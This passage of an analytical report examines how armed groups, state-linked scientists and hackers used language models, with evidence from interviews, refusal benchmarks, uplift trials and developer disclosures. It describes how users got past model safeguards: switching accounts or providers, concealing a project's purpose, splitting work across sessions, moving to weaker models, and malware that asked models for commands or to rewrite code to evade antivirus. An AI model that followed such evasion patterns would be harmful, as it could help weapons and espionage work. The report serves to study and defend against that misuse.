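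The models sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks, but the former members considered this manageable. Trained users looked for ways around a refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help, or changed accounts when one was blocked or became risky to use. Google's survey of Gemini during 2024 described hackers whose copied jailbreaks failed, including one who gave up. Boko Haram's users had coaching and could choose among several providers, so they were a harder test of the safeguards.

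Juelich's evidence is strongest on how the group organised its use of AI. Members of two hostile factions, with different trainers, gave similar accounts of specialist units and restricted access, so it is unlikely that a few of them invented these details to boast. The interviews can't show how common each practice was, because the 27 interviewees were people a researcher could reach, not a random sample. They also can't confirm what the models answered. None of the six weapons cases Anthropic described in September 2026 came from Nigeria, although the former members named Claude among the models they used. Anthropic chose its most notable recent cases, so the lack of a Nigerian case does not contradict Juelich, but it means her account has no support from a developer's records.

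Evidence of what the group gained is even weaker. Former members credited AI with bigger explosions and better-coordinated attacks. But the foreign operatives who taught them about chatbots belonged to networks that had long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics, and experience alone might have taught commanders to send fewer men. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it.

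The former members often compared using AI with trial and error. "Trial and error can kill you," one told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." If he was right, using a chatbot spared the group accidents and wasted attempts, which is real uplift for a camp with few experts. Any one provider's model probably added much less, since the group already moved among several. Juelich made a similar point about safeguards, telling the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

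Outsiders had largely missed this. GNET described African groups' use of AI as unsophisticated in June 2025, but ISWAP's training sessions had been going on since 2023, according to the interviewees. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, argues that the relevant information is split among different groups. AI companies see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies hold classified reports and researchers talk to former members. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could compare what they know. The centre could check Juelich's interviews against developers' records, which no one outside the companies can do now.

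### Twenty-seven models and 2,300 requests

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, published a benchmark that tested whether language models would refuse to help terrorists. Researchers sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on what real terrorists had wanted to know. They judged that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. The share was 42% when they claimed to be asking for research purposes.

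The models refused outright in 57% of tests, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted on the link blog skybrian. If that figure and the 32% refer to the same set of requests, about one answer in nine was neither a full refusal nor usable. The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives, but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

DW says in introducing the results that about a third of chatbots might help, but the 32% is a share of requests, not of chatbots. Every model could have answered about a third of the time, or a few could have answered nearly everything while the rest refused. An attacker would much prefer the second, because he needs only one permissive model and can choose which one he uses.

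He can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of producing a usable answer, three attempts would give him a 69% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. Switching to a different model, as Boko Haram's specialists did, makes the attempts more independent.

These considerations suggest that the benchmark understates what a persistent group could get from the models, but it may overstate the danger in other ways. The researchers judged whether answers were usable without trying them, and a convincing answer can still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The test also ended when the model replied, whereas a real user who kept asking about bombs might lose his account or be investigated by the police.

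Above all, DW's account gives no comparison with a search engine. A usable answer about knives tells an attacker almost nothing new, so the low refusal rate for knives matters little. The refusal rate matters more for chemical weapons, where a good answer might save someone a long search or correct a dangerous error. Estimating uplift from the 32% would require a controlled trial. Scientists have run such trials for biology, but one that had volunteers plan attacks would be much harder to justify.

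### Whether AI changes terrorism

Several researchers doubt that this amounts to a transformation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and openly available tools, and will use them opportunistically as AI becomes part of everyday software. It also warns that many claims about the danger rest on worst-case scenarios rather than on anything terrorists have done.

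The historical record partly supports the sceptics. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorist groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, but investigators have not confidently traced any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. During the same years, attackers killed many people with knives and vehicles. Terrorists have tended to adopt new ways of communicating early but to choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain.

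A chatbot fits that pattern better than a laboratory does, because it costs little or nothing, works on a phone and can help with whatever weapon the group already has. The sceptics' historical argument is therefore strong against predictions of exotic weapons but much weaker against the use Juelich describes. She agrees that the public debate has dwelt too much on catastrophe. Hersman calls the actual use "operational assistance" and gives surveillance, choosing targets and basic advice on bombs as examples.

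Boko Haram's members do not seem to have felt much conflict between their religion and using AI. One former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Some sceptics had also expected religion to slow jihadists' adoption of AI, since movements that prize scriptural authority might distrust a machine's answers. But Boko Haram's members were asking about weapons and tactics, and a group may trust a chatbot with those while refusing to let it interpret scripture.

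Hadley and Dass disagree more about consequences than about the technology. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information, but thinks that models let people who lacked time, resources or ability get "much further, much faster". Dass accepts the gain in speed but doubts that it makes attacks more successful, because success depends on many other things. Dass is probably right about a stabbing. Hadley's argument is more persuasive for an organisation that attacks month after month, because it can use a model to help fix what went wrong and then try again. A group that loses fewer fighters and bomb-makers can also keep going longer, even if none of its attacks looks new.

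The evidence so far supports the view that AI's effect is cumulative. Such an effect can still be serious, and it would be hard to detect because an armed group's results also depend on its money, its enemies and its other sources of advice. Juelich and CSIS differ mostly over urgency. Juelich wants governments to treat the problem as a present threat. The counterargument is that counter-terrorism officers have limited time, and state-backed hacking may deserve it more than chatbots do.

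### Three missile programmes in northern Yemen

The Yemeni case is harder to fit into this dispute, because the users were building weapons more ambitious than a homemade bomb. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a group in northern Yemen, which it calls GTG-87001, had used Claude in three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missile designs that the group called R2000. One of those designs included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies very fast and can manoeuvre on the way to its target.

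The group reached Claude through the hosted service and used Claude Code, the programming tool that GTG-1002 had also used. Anthropic reports that Claude worked "in place of human software engineers" on the programs that steer and stabilise a missile. The group ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third checked the code.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. The users concealed the software's purpose and divided the work among separate sessions, so that no single session revealed their full aim. GTG-1002 had hidden its spying campaign in a similar way. This tactic is especially hard to counter with guidance software, because much of the underlying engineering is also used in civilian aircraft and drones.

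The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the users asked Claude within hours to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever deployed a working weapon. It closed the accounts it could link to them and shared what it knew with governments and other companies.

The group still had some help after the ban because it had already built a set of simulation tools that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. A simulator lets engineers test a design before they build and fire it, which saves hardware and time, but it doesn't write new guidance software or explain a failed launch. To replace Claude, the group could turn to another company's hosted model or download an open-weight one.

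### How much Claude added

Claude's clearest contribution was doing the work of software engineers. Without it, the group would have had to find engineers, train them or do without, and people with experience of missile guidance are rare. In GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), the analyst Akash Shah argues that this shortage has historically kept non-state groups from building advanced weapons. Shah calls the case the first publicly documented instance, at this scale, of such a group replacing an engineering team with a commercial coding agent.

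The comparison with a team needs some qualification, because Anthropic found that the users in its weapons-development cases already had expertise with their hardware and access to it. Claude filled a gap in a group that had other engineering skills. A person without that background could not have built a rocket by asking the same questions. A failed test also does not show how good the software was, since a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its guidance.

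The three programmes had also probably reached different stages. Anthropic reports a test flight only for the guided rocket. For the ballistic missile, it gives the range the group was aiming for. Anthropic saw only part of the work, so the group may have got further with help from elsewhere, or may have had little more than designs.

Shah also sees a wider pattern that includes the Russian freelancers who used Claude to design a swarm of attack drones. He argues that two unrelated groups in different conflicts independently used a commercial tool to make up for a shortage of specialists. The cases are similar, but the freelancers were a specialised technical team with ties, in Anthropic's judgement, to a regional university. Two cases found by one company can show that the method appeals to small engineering groups, but not how many groups have tried it or whether it produces working weapons.

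Claude may become more useful for this kind of work. In Anthropic's own tests, published alongside the report, its models made steady progress on simulated weapons-development tasks. The company has added filters meant to detect and block requests about weapons and powerful explosives.

### The link to the Houthis and Iran

Anthropic never names the Houthis in its report, as Shalev (2026) points out in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*. Shalev contrasts this with the Associated Press, which referred to users in "Houthi-held Yemen". In the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz considers it clear from the context that the report means the Houthis. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) notes that the Houthis were on the offensive in Yemen when the report appeared.

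The inference is strong. The Houthis control most of northern Yemen and have an established missile force, and it is hard to imagine anyone there test-firing a guided rocket for long without their knowledge. But the group could have been part of the Houthis' weapons programme, a contractor, or a workshop hoping to sell them a design. Anthropic may know more than it has published, but the public evidence shows little more than a probable link to the Houthis.

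If the group did work for the Houthis, Claude was one source of help among several. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone parts from shipments seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iran continues to supply equipment. Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* reports that the Houthis increasingly assemble and manufacture weapons at home. People in Tehran and northern Yemen draw up the plans, and contractors and smugglers bring in parts by indirect routes. The Houthis had been firing missiles at Israel since October 2023, so Claude did not introduce their long-range capability.

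Iranian engineers would be the obvious alternative to Claude, and probably a better one, because they have built and flown such missiles. But Iranian support was under strain in 2026. The Stimson Center reported that Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where the smuggling route starts, was under sustained bombardment, and that an attack there on 23 March had killed a senior Revolutionary Guards naval commander. That month, forces of Yemen's internationally recognised government intercepted three vessels in less than 20 days. One had left Bandar Abbas while the port was under attack, carrying copper wire and medicines but, as far as is known, no missile parts.

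A movement in that position has more reason to do its own engineering. Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the bombardment, though it does not say when the Yemeni group began. But Claude could not replace smuggled parts. The Stimson Center notes that even weapons assembled in Yemen need imported components at every level. Software can help a workshop make better use of the parts it has, but a shortage of engines or electronics would still delay all three programmes.

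The gap between Claude's uplift and its marginal effect depends on what other help the group could still get. If the group still had Iranian advisers, Claude may have saved them some routine programming. If the war had cut the group off from them, Claude may have supplied knowledge that the group would otherwise have needed years to develop. Another company's model might have supplied the same knowledge, unless it refused more of the requests or wrote worse code.

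### Terrorist group or government

The United States legally classifies the Houthis as terrorists, and GNET treats the Yemeni group as a non-state actor, but in most other respects it resembles a government. *Assessing the Houthi War Effort Since October 2023* estimates that it held about 110,000 square kilometres of territory from 2018 to 2023. By American estimates, 20 to 24 million people lived under its control in 2023. Unlike a lone attacker, it can give engineers salaries, workshops and somewhere to launch a rocket.

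The usual ranking of misusers, from amateurs at the bottom to state-backed groups at the top, has no obvious place for such a movement. Boko Haram's factions also have territory, commanders and specialist units, but they asked about weapons they already used. The Yemeni group was attempting guided and long-range missiles, which previously only states developed. Unlike an amateur, it had a rocket in which to install the software, and enough skill and equipment to act on Claude's answers. It needed those answers because it was short of specialists and could not hire more engineers as a rich state could.

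Safeguards designed around novices could overlook users like these. A developer that asks only whether a model can guide an untrained person through a whole weapons project will conclude that it can't, and may miss the help the model gives to a group that lacks just one of the many skills it needs. The Yemeni group's separate sessions also looked more like ordinary engineering than an amateur's request for a bomb. Anthropic had to connect the accounts and work out what the pieces of software were for to recognise the programme.

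## Trials of whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

Developers worry about untrained users mainly because a model could guide someone with little scientific training through biological weapons work that has so far needed a skilled team. A biological attack might kill a great many people, but hardly anyone has tried one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, found 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero.

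Developers therefore can't learn much about this danger by waiting for misuse, as they do with hacking. But researchers can have volunteers write a plan or do laboratory tasks with harmless materials in place of the dangerous work, and randomly choose which of them get a chatbot. This has made biology the main area with controlled trials of uplift. Unlike developers' reports on banned accounts, these trials have a comparison group of people who do the same work with the internet but without a language model.

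### Two trials on paper

In RAND's exercise, teams of three played the attackers in four invented scenarios, including one involving a doomsday cult and another involving a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

Eight experts scored the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operation. Mouton and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which lowers a plan's score more than an ordinary average would if either part is weak. A plan with 9 for its operation and 1 for its biology would get 3 instead of 5.

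The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough for an attacker to use.

With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. The four internet-only teams scored from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times as wide as the gap between the two groups. One of those teams used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. One of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web.

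Results from three extra teams suggested that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two teams that knew little about biology or language models wrote the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans, although both had a chatbot. A team skilled at getting round safeguards wrote the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its strong biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. That team also had an easier assessment, with half as many experts and no formal discussion of the scores.

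The result applied only to planning and to chatbots from the summer of 2023. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it might be an overstatement to conclude from such a test that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out the same month and describes a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly gave people access to either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of making a weapon. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

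Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Because testing many differences at once will turn up some by chance, OpenAI set a stricter standard for each comparison, and neither gain was statistically significant by that standard. OpenAI acknowledged that a single test of total accuracy, without this correction, would have given a significant result. It also argued that the usual standards are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a safety test it may be much worse to miss a real effect.

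The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get past its safeguards. The trial therefore can't show whether the biologists gained more because of their training or because of the version they used. OpenAI also did not know how large a gain in accuracy would be dangerous.

The trial tested participants' written answers and did not require them to make anything. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already easy to find online, yet biological attacks were rare. They thought that a lack of laboratory access and experience was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If so, a written test could detect a real improvement in people's answers that would make little difference to what they could build.

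### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with biology work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and advised on it, but had no authority over the design.

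The second group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Before random assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using language models.

The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of making a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, one of which was to grow cells and keep them healthy.

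| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The main result is very uncertain because so few people in either group completed the core set. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with models more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

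The model group showed signs of smaller gains. It did better at growing cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session and fell just short across all participants. On average, it also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

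The researchers then combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the experiment, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance. The result still suggests that very large gains on such tasks were unlikely with the models of mid-2025.

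### What held the novices back

Much laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognizing unhealthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can demonstrate a movement. Over the eight weeks, the people who used models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were missing something.

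Using the models more did not help either, at least with growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, but a novice may not notice the problem. Tests in which a model answers questions written by experts could therefore exaggerate how much the model would help a novice.

But lack of manual skill explains only part of the result. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. The model group had more trouble with a task that required analysis and choosing the right materials, because the models often gave wrong answers. Its members first requested supplies sooner than the internet-only group did, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

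Newer models are likely to make fewer of these mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, can outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. A better model would not give a beginner practical skill, though software that watches someone work and corrects them might help. The 2025 result is therefore a better guide to how far a person can get without practice than to how well the models of late 2026 can help with design and analysis, for which it is a poor guide.

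The trial was easier than a real attack in several ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything in secret, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

All three trials used the internet as the baseline, so they estimate uplift over the internet rather than the marginal effect of releasing a particular model. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so if one company had withheld its model, they would still have had the other two.

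### Whom Anthropic's rules have in mind

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that somebody has already developed. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, according to *CB Threat Models*, notes on one of the company's system cards (developers' published reports on a model's abilities and risks). An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background, so the threshold covers people much like those in the laboratory trial.

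The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and more capable users. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes it as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Testers therefore check whether a model can do the work of expert researchers or speed it up considerably.

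Anthropic's rules used to refer to governments directly. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes part of the earlier definition of the higher level, which described a model that could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. The blogger points out that a model could have given a state a lot of help without reaching that level.

MCNAIR's description of a well-resourced team does not name state programmes, but a state laboratory would fit it, so the current threshold appears to cover them. But the threshold still depends on whether a model can replace rare expertise. A state that already employs the experts might work faster with the help of a model that falls below the threshold.

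Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. A company can treat a model this way as a precaution, applying the safeguards without having shown that a novice could succeed.

Anthropic's decisions about its strongest models have concerned the higher threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it, but found this less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced actors. It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026.

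Such tests may not give much warning of a dangerous model. MCNAIR found that the assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on tests that take a lot of human work, and the newest automated test it knew of for the higher threshold dated from May. If models improve every few months and new tests come out more slowly, a model could cross the threshold before anyone has a good way to detect that it has. A trial like the one in Cambridge takes even longer. The Cambridge results came out six months after the trial ended, when several of the models tested already had successors.

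*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a partial remedy: adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has begun to remove. It points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had reached only the lower threshold. Warning levels would make this practice more explicit and could prompt a developer to act earlier, but somebody would still have to design tests for each obstacle.

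Anthropic also gives different users different access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement also hinders legitimate scientists. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still passing requests in several fields of biology to another model, Opus 5, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research.

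### Five cases involving working scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also disclosed the missile work in Yemen, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and none of the cases involved a novice or a terrorist group. Four of the five projects had links to a state. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

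The reseller that returned within days of its ban in May 2026 had dozens of customers in the life sciences, some of them at military institutions. One request was for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on changes that could make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the exchanges about the application. After the reseller returned, however, Claude helped edit papers from the same project. The papers described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

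In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have.

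A customer of a different reseller got more help. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The project concerned genes that help a family of viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

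The last two cases involved toxins. Both researchers described largely medical aims and worked within state-supported programmes. One of them asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either researcher, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

### What the cases mean for a debate about terrorists

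The argument about terrorists concerns whether a model could give someone who wants to do harm the ability they lack. These scientists already had much of that ability, but outsiders could not tell the purpose of their work. The scientists had training and colleagues, and some had access to specialised laboratories, so they were much less likely to face the obstacles that stopped the novices in Cambridge.

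A scientist's intentions may not show whether their work will contribute to weapons. Anthropic compares the problem with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A model that could tell whether its user was sincere would still have helped them.

A classifier works best when the request itself is suspicious, as a novice's question about a known weapon might be, and works badly when an expert asks a normal scientific question whose answer has both medical and military uses. Anthropic concluded that developers need to know who their users are and which institutions they work for, and to keep enough data to investigate them. It now considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Such programmes would also affect honest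 scientists, particularly those working in countries the company excludes.

The five cases do not show that terrorists are a minor concern, because Anthropic chose notable examples and had deliberately looked for activity linked to the institutions of hostile states. One search covering 30 days of such activity found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A lone attacker who asked a few harmless-looking questions would probably not have appeared in that search, nor would anyone using a downloaded model. Members of Boko Haram have described using chatbots for weapons and tactics, but their accounts concern bombs and military equipment, not biology.

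The cases also do not measure uplift. A virologist can write a grant application without Claude, so the hour Opus 5 took shows only how quickly the work can now be done. The reseller's customers could also get some help from the other models it used. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

Like the missile work in Yemen, the trials weaken the assumption that a model is safe if it can't enable a beginner to make a weapon. Beginners far outnumber virologists, which is a good reason to keep testing them, but the trials offer little evidence on experts. Only OpenAI's trial measured trained biologists as a separate group, and it used a written test and GPT-4.

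## State-linked groups using openly released models

Anthropic caught the missile engineers in Yemen and the virologists because both groups were using a hosted model. When a group downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, outsiders usually find out by luck. Outsiders learned about the best-known case because the people responsible had published a paper.

### ChatBIT, a military chatbot based on Llama

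*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report published on 1 November 2024, described a chatbot called ChatBIT. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions had made it by fine-tuning Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulated training and command.

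Accounts differ on which Llama model they used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B, as does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), but they date its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B, and so does Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), although Cheung also links the model to Llama 2. The base was therefore probably the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama. Meta had offered those weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody leaked them online within about a week.

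The team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models, and questioned what the team had achieved. Her comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less text than training from scratch. That many records can teach a model specialised vocabulary and a style of answering, but they are unlikely to make it reason much better.

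ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue should beat a general chatbot on military questions, and neither score measures whether an answer would help a commander.

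Press reports made the result sound stronger by saying the model reached 90% of GPT-4's performance. They had misreported a claim about another model, Vicuna, whose developers said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Chinese researchers did not report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes how engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 in simulated air combat. Llama set the broad approach to jamming an enemy's radar, and a second program made the rapid adjustments. Together they raised the simulation's jamming score by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at the arms manufacturer NORINCO studied using the largest Llama 2 to make simulated troops behave more realistically. Police in the Zhejiang city of Yueqing looked at using Llama to summarise reports and decide which incidents to handle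 first.

The AVIC figure is a rare measurement of uplift, though only in a simulation. It does not show how much difference Llama's release made, because AVIC did not report another model's score in the same role. By 2024 Chinese companies were publishing capable models. The Chinese researchers complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text, a weakness a domestic model would not have had. Llama probably saved these teams some effort in 2023, when there were fewer alternatives, and much less a year later.

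### Meta's reply and its own military customers

Meta's licence forbade using Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". Meta could do little more than object, since the PLA's researchers already had the weights.

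A company spokesperson also told Gizmodo that the role of a single outdated American model was "irrelevant", given that China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. In ChatBIT's case, this is a good argument that access to the American model made little difference.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the US military. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that American agencies working on defence and national security could use the models, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Some of this work was already under way, so Meta can't have started it in response to the news about ChatBIT. But the announcement undercut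 any claim that the models were of no military use. In practice, Scale AI differed from the Academy of Military Science in having Meta's permission.

Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the world would eventually settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with the Linux operating system, and that democracies would be better off if that standard were American. He may be right about who gains influence from open models, but his argument doesn't cover what a rival army gains from them.

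### Malware that asked a model for its commands

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware it called LAMEHUG and linked it to APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had seen APT28 use it against Ukraine in June. It was the first malware Google had observed querying a language model in a live operation.

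The program posed as an image generator. While the victim clicked through its screens, it sent requests in plain English to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned short Windows commands for listing details of the computer and copying documents. The malware ran these commands without checking them and sent the results to a server the hackers controlled.

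Code written in advance would almost certainly have stolen the documents just as well. For decades, hackers have written programs that catalogue a computer and copy its files. APT28 had more than enough skill to write one, although its members had asked OpenAI's models for help with simple file-handling scripts before OpenAI closed their accounts in 2024. The requests to the model were also written into the malware in advance, so the model did not choose what to steal or adapt the attack to the victim.

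The model may have helped the malware avoid detection. The model could word the same command differently each time, and the commands did not appear in the program itself, where security software might have recognised them. But the malware needed a working connection to an outside service, and a wrong answer from the model would have made the theft fail. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not report how many computers the program had infected or whether it escaped detection for longer than ordinary malware. Google did find newer versions with better concealment, which suggests APT28 thought the idea worth developing.

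APT28 used Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, rather than running the model itself, and probably used stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could cancel those tokens, and copies of the malware that relied on them would then stop getting commands. So a company that hosts an open-weight model can still control access to the copy it runs. But a model with 32 billion weights fits on one well-equipped computer, and a group with APT28's resources could easily have set up its own copy.

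PROMPTFLUX, another program from the same period, was experimental malware by an unknown author. It sent requests to Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus products would not recognise it. Because Google hosts Gemini, it was able to disable the accounts and other assets behind the malware. It also used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. Alibaba could improve the next version of Qwen in the same way, but this would not change copies that people had already downloaded.

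### A model on the victim's computers

In September 2026 Google reported activity that it suspected was the work of UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group that has spied on academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the hackers installed open-weight models inside cloud accounts they had already broken into, which kept their prompts away from the companies that monitor hosted models. The group also seems to have avoided paying for the computers.

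ITPro describes this as part of a major campaign against US medical facilities and states UNC6508's role as fact. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports only that Google suspects the group. None of these accounts identifies the model or explains what the hackers used it for.

UNC6508 broke into one medical research university in September 2023 and stayed until investigators discovered it in November 2025, CyberScoop reports. During the wider campaign, it installed custom malware that survived software updates, stole an administrator's password and used ordinary email rules to forward selected messages to itself. Google observed the group's locally run models in the second quarter of 2026, after that campaign had come to light. The group did not need a model to break in, and its existing methods had already worked for two years.

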